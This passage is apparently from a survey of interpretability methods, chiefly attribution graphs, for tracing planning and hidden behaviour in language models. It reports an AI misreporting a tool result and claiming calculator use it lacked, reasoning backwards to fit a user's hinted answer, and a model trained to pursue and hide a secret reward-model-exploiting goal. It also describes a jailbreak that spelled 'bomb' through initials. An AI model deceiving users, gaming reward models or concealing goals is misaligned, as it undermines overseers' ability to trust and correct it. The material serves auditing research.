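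CircuitLasso is less suitable for tracing planning. Words like "night" and "light" often appear together in verse, so a regression could connect their features even if the model doesn't plan.

The main examples in these papers cover subject–verb agreement, state capitals, addition, names and grammatical acceptability, none of which is a planning task. Agreement is the closest to planning, since one word determines the form of another, but the model has already read the noun when it predicts the verb, whereas in "an accountant" the noun comes after the article it determines.

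## Tracing long outputs and complex behaviour

Articles and rhymes suit circuit tracing because each is a single predictable word from which researchers can start the graph. A model with a secret goal might instead pursue it through hundreds of ordinary words, none of which reveals the goal. To explain such behaviour, researchers need to trace from something other than a word and cover far more tokens than anyone could read graphs for.

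### Tracing from a direction

Even a refusal is hard to trace from a single output word. In one test, Lindsey and colleagues hid the word "bomb" in a request by spelling it with the initials of other words. Haiku put the word together and began to comply, then started its second sentence with "However" and refused. In the graph for "However", one group of refusal features lowered the word's score because they promoted a blunter refusal beginning with "I". A token graph combines the decision to refuse with the choice of wording, so a feature that supports refusing can appear to oppose it.

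Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing from a direction in activation space that represents the action itself. A researcher could find the direction for refusal by subtracting the model's average activations on requests it answers from its average activations on requests it refuses. Hanna and Ameisen did not try this, because Qwen3 models of up to 14B parameters struggle with the complex tasks that would require it.

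An ordinary edge depends on the target feature's encoder vector. Here, the chosen direction replaces that vector, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

Some researchers avoid tracing a long output by making a complex behaviour show in one token. Mao and colleagues ended their prompts with the opening of a structured record, so the model's next token revealed its choice. This requires knowing in advance where the choice will appear. Another option is to trace from many tokens. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tracing from a loss over a whole scripted reply, using 400 concepts injected into a model's activations. The gradients identified layers, attention heads and positions, including the markers between turns, but not individual features.

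### What concept graphs found

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) puts tracing from a direction into practice and calls it concept-targeted attribution. In one example, a harassment report quotes a toxic remark and the model continues with a harmless word such as "removed". A graph for "removed" would not explain how the model recognised the remark as toxic.

They used open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and studied four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Each concept's direction was the difference between the average last-token activations on 5,000 texts with the property and 5,000 without it. They traced from a layer where the average score rose steeply, since a later layer might only be carrying forward what an earlier one had computed.

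They then built two graphs for each prompt, one from the concept and one from the next token. They removed the features found only in the concept graph, only in the token graph, or in both. The table gives the resulting concept score and, in brackets, how often the next token changed.

| Model and concept | Original score | Concept-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
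|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing something and saying it rely on separable circuits. The toxicity results support this fairly well, but the truthfulness results do not, because in Gemma most of the score depended on the shared features, and in Llama removing the concept-only features had no effect. The method also partly builds in the separation. Features missing from the token graph are already ranked as unimportant for the token, so removing them should rarely change it. The experiment is better evidence that the graphs rank features correctly than that the model uses separate circuits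 for knowing and saying.

The graphs also helped check what each direction represented. In the reasoning graphs, one feature appeared for 71 prompts that required reasoning and for none that required only recall. It was active on comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it responded to a type of question rather than to reasoning. An informative feature for truthfulness responded to place names, probably because many false statements in the data put a city in the wrong country. A direction for "deception" could likewise represent something that only accompanied deception in the examples.

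Palit and colleagues also used 35 measures of graph structure to predict the probes' accuracy at each layer of Gemma. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the actual accuracy, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. The layers with accurate probes had graphs dominated by a few strong features. The pattern was weaker in Llama.

Researchers could use the same method to trace the direction for a rhyme at the line break in Gemma 3 27B back to the features that produce it. The graph would show how the representation forms, but not whether the model uses it. Qwen3 32B seems not to use the rhyme stored at its line break, so a concept graph might show in detail how the model forms a representation that never influences the poem.

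### An answer that fits a hint

The closest existing case to a plan spanning several steps of reasoning comes from a maths problem. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly.

Haiku wrote out its steps and gave a value for the cosine beginning with 0.8. In the graph for the digit 8, features for the user's suggested answer, 4, and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the 8. Haiku had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new answer.

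On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku computed the square root of 64 and reached the right answer regardless of what answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem without a hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out that their method had missed one.

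Haiku chose 0.8 to suit a later result, as it chose "like" to lead to "rabbit". But the user supplied the goal, so the graph shows how Haiku reached a given target, not how it would set one. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku attended to the hint, because the attention patterns are frozen. And the researchers already suspected what they would find, while an auditor examining an unfamiliar answer might not.

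### A goal the model was trained to hide

In a separate experiment, Anthropic produced a model with a secret goal. The researchers trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit.

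Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model and found one that responds to descriptions of the biases. It was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the chat format and kept the same text, it was active in only one of them. They also found several related features and traced three biased responses.

| Biased response | Traced word | Effect of suppressing the bias features |
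|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the task after a requested poem | "And" | The added rhyme falls from about 48% to 12% |
| Adding civic advice to a list of law schools | First word after the list | Advice to call 9-1-1 falls from 42% to 6%, and advice to vote from 56% to 0% |
| Recommending chocolate for soup | "Chocolate" | The answer becomes "vegetables" |

The bias features contributed to all three cases, which is good evidence that a single persistent representation influences quite different behaviours. They contributed only weakly in the soup case. Ordinary recipe features by themselves promoted "chocolate" more strongly, so training had apparently created a habit as well as the goal.

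The graphs show a constant influence on the first word of each addition. They don't show the model choosing between ways to score well with the reward model, or preparing for one in its earlier words, so they are not yet evidence of planning. The case was also favourable for the method, because documents describing the goal were in the CLT's training data and the researchers already knew the goal. Few people who didn't know it would think to trace the word "And".

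### One graph for every token

Each of these graphs explains a single token. For Qwen3 14B, at a minute or two per graph, tracing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about a day of computing, or longer if memory limits slow the work as the text grows. Reading the graphs would take even longer, at least 1,000 hours, based on Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that a trained person needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from each one.

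A series of graphs can also miss the event that matters. For the hidden "bomb" request, Lindsey and colleagues traced several of the words Haiku wrote before it refused. The graphs mostly showed copying and grammar. They showed no strong path towards a refusal and didn't show why it was missing. The researchers found a likely reason by inspecting features directly. Features for making a bomb became active only after Haiku itself had written "To make a bomb". When the researchers turned on one of these features earlier, at the word "bomb", Haiku could refuse immediately.

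Researchers have reduced the number of graphs needed for written reasoning by working with whole steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes building one transcoder graph for each step. Palit and colleagues cite it as showing that the structure of these graphs is largely enough to tell valid reasoning from invalid. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses selected tokens to build a graph for each sentence, to find reasoning that doesn't match the model's computation. Both approaches lose some detail, and selecting tokens can leave out the one where a plan forms.

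Other methods cover a whole text by leaving out internal features. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a table in which each row records how much every earlier token influenced one generated token. Researchers can then trace influence back through the intermediate tokens to the prompt, much as they add up indirect influence in a feature graph.

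For long conversations, *Tokengeist* (2026) traces dependencies between turns instead of tokens. It finds the earlier turns that a passage depends on, then repeats the search from each one. On a benchmark of 685 conversations, tracing everything in a single pass recovered 11% to 38% of the true sources across four open models, while the repeated search recovered 82% to 94%.

A graph whose nodes are pieces of text can't show a latent plan, because the plan never appears in the text. For the carrot couplet, it could at most show that the line break influenced "rabbit". A researcher could still use that to choose which positions to examine with a feature graph, so it seems sensible to start with a graph of the whole text that takes little compute, then make a few detailed ones.

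*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) narrows the question by introducing transcoders that capture only the difference between a base model and its reasoning version. In the resulting graphs, the base model's MLPs have no nodes and only carry signals between the adapter's features. The method suits questions about what training added, such as a hidden goal. It would be less suitable for studying Qwen3's planning of "an", which the base models could already do.

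### Connections that hold across prompts

Finding out whether a model plans in general, and not just in one couplet, requires connections that hold across prompts. The fixed part of each virtual weight, which runs straight through the residual stream, is one such connection, called a global weight. The main obstacle to using global weights is interference, the accidental overlap of unrelated features. The larger CLT for Gemma 2 2B has about 2.5 million features, but the residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions, so most of the feature vectors can't be at right angles to each other. The dot product of two random unit vectors in that space typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. Among millions of pairs, some reach 0.1 by chance, and these may rank above real connections.

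The correction that Ameisen and colleagues use is

$$V'_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{s \to t},$$

where V is the global weight from feature s to feature t, a stands for a feature's activation, and E is an average over many tokens. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated partners and kept sensible ones such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But some connections ranked high after the correction although their original weights were tiny. The ranking therefore partly reflects which features occur together, and not only which ones affect each other.

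Restricting the subject matter worked better. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for the numbers being added fed into "lookup" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. That lookup feature fed into features for sums ending in 5, as did one for 7 and 8.

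The lookup features are there for a mathematical reason. A feature's pre-activation h is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature that detects a sum of 5 should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature therefore can't recognise a sum in a single step. The global weights show the intermediate step for the whole range of problems rather than for a single problem.

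The same method might work for Qwen3's choice between "a" and "an". The features for "accountant", "acc" and "an" are all active at the same token, and a researcher could restrict the analysis to the 458 prompts to see whether different professions feed into the same "an" features. The method is much less suitable for couplets, because these global weights leave out attention, which has to carry Haiku's plan from the line break to the end of the line. Even a complete set of global weights might not contain a single planning circuit, because Hanna and Ameisen found that the features involved differ from task to task.

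### Automating the reading

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates the grouping and naming of features. A language model writes a few short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and a program records where each feature is active in them. For example, one feature in the Dallas prompt was most active at "is". In the new prompts, it was most active on various small words just before "capital", so the program labelled it as promoting "capital". Fixed rules sort the features into four roles, and features with the same role and name form a supernode.

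For the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B, the program placed 458 features in eight supernodes. The subgraph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A published version labelled by people had 21 features in five supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The program's higher scores are to be expected because it used more than 20 times as many features, so tests on the model are more informative.

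In these tests, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another. They tried to change the answer from each of the other 49 state capitals to Austin. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones, six with the features that had the most influence in the graph, and none with random features. Over all pairs of states, the automatic groups succeeded 73% of the time. Their success rate was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names.

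These rates use the best result from several combinations of features and steering strengths, so they overstate how often a single intervention chosen in advance would work. The random features had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair. The automatic method is roughly as good as a person on this task and takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a modest GPU. Birardi and Paulo tested it only on two-step factual questions. The program searches at most seven tokens away to name a feature that promotes a word, but a planned rhyme can be further ahead.

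In one of their controls, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did on three of the four subjects, although the random features rarely produced the intended new answer. Suppressing a word is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the features responsible for it. Replacing it with a chosen word, such as "rabbit" with "green", is a stronger test. The search for plans in code relied mainly on suppression, so the same limitation applies there.

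Language models can also interpret circuits more freely. For example, *ADAG* reports groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that investigates one circuit component at a time. In each round, it examines the latest results, proposes three to five explanations and chooses the next experiments, which can include interventions.

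Such agents are hard to evaluate. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) cites evidence that comparing their explanations with published ones is unreliable, because the agent may have memorised the publication. It also notes that earlier benchmarks tested whether a method finds the right components, not whether it explains them, and proposes a benchmark for explanations. For planning, the published account of "rabbit" would be a particularly poor test, since it is probably in a recent model's training data.

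### An attribution graph in a safety audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a case where an attribution graph changed how researchers interpreted worrying behaviour. In one test, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but Opus told the user that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that Opus was misreporting the result on purpose.

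The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. Opus had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, it attended more to this earlier answer than to the tool's result. Preparing information early and retrieving it later resembles the forward half of planning. But nothing in the graph suggests that the model chose its other words to lead up to 491.

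Deception features were also active after Opus had written 491. Anthropic concludes that the model probably recognised the false report only after making it. The graph supports this order because it shows a cause for the number that doesn't involve deception. However, the error nodes could contain another cause, and the evidence covers only one number in one transcript.

### The case for simpler tools

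The same audit used simpler methods for most of its interpretability work. The researchers monitored sparse autoencoder features on many training transcripts. Excluding spurious activations, they found that one group of features related to being tested was active in about one transcript in 1,000. They could not have searched for events this rare by reading attribution graphs.

They also used activation oracles, copies of the model trained to describe activations in words. Earlier versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In five examples, the oracles' descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote in it. In one, the user described drinking vodka at 3 AM while their mother slept in the next room, and an autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the word "next". This shows that the model had predicted the user's language early. The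 prediction probably caused the Russian reply, but showing that would require an intervention.

Simple experiments can also establish causes. In the maths problem, changing the user's hint was enough to show that Haiku's answer depended on it. The graph also showed Haiku dividing by 5, which helps explain how it reached the number but isn't needed to judge whether its reasoning was honest. Similarly, Maar and colleagues used steering vectors to test rhymes in 23 models, far more than anyone has traced with transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen accept that probes and interventions can test for planning as they define it, but object that each task then needs new probes and the result is less detailed.

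Lindsey and colleagues reply that the hard part is often knowing what to test. Simple tools work well once someone has a hypothesis, but a graph can reveal a step that nobody thought to look for. They report several such surprises, but admit that they did not record their expectations beforehand. They also doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the right tool in the long run. In the Opus audit, however, the hypothesis of deception came from simpler tools, and the researchers used the graph to test it.
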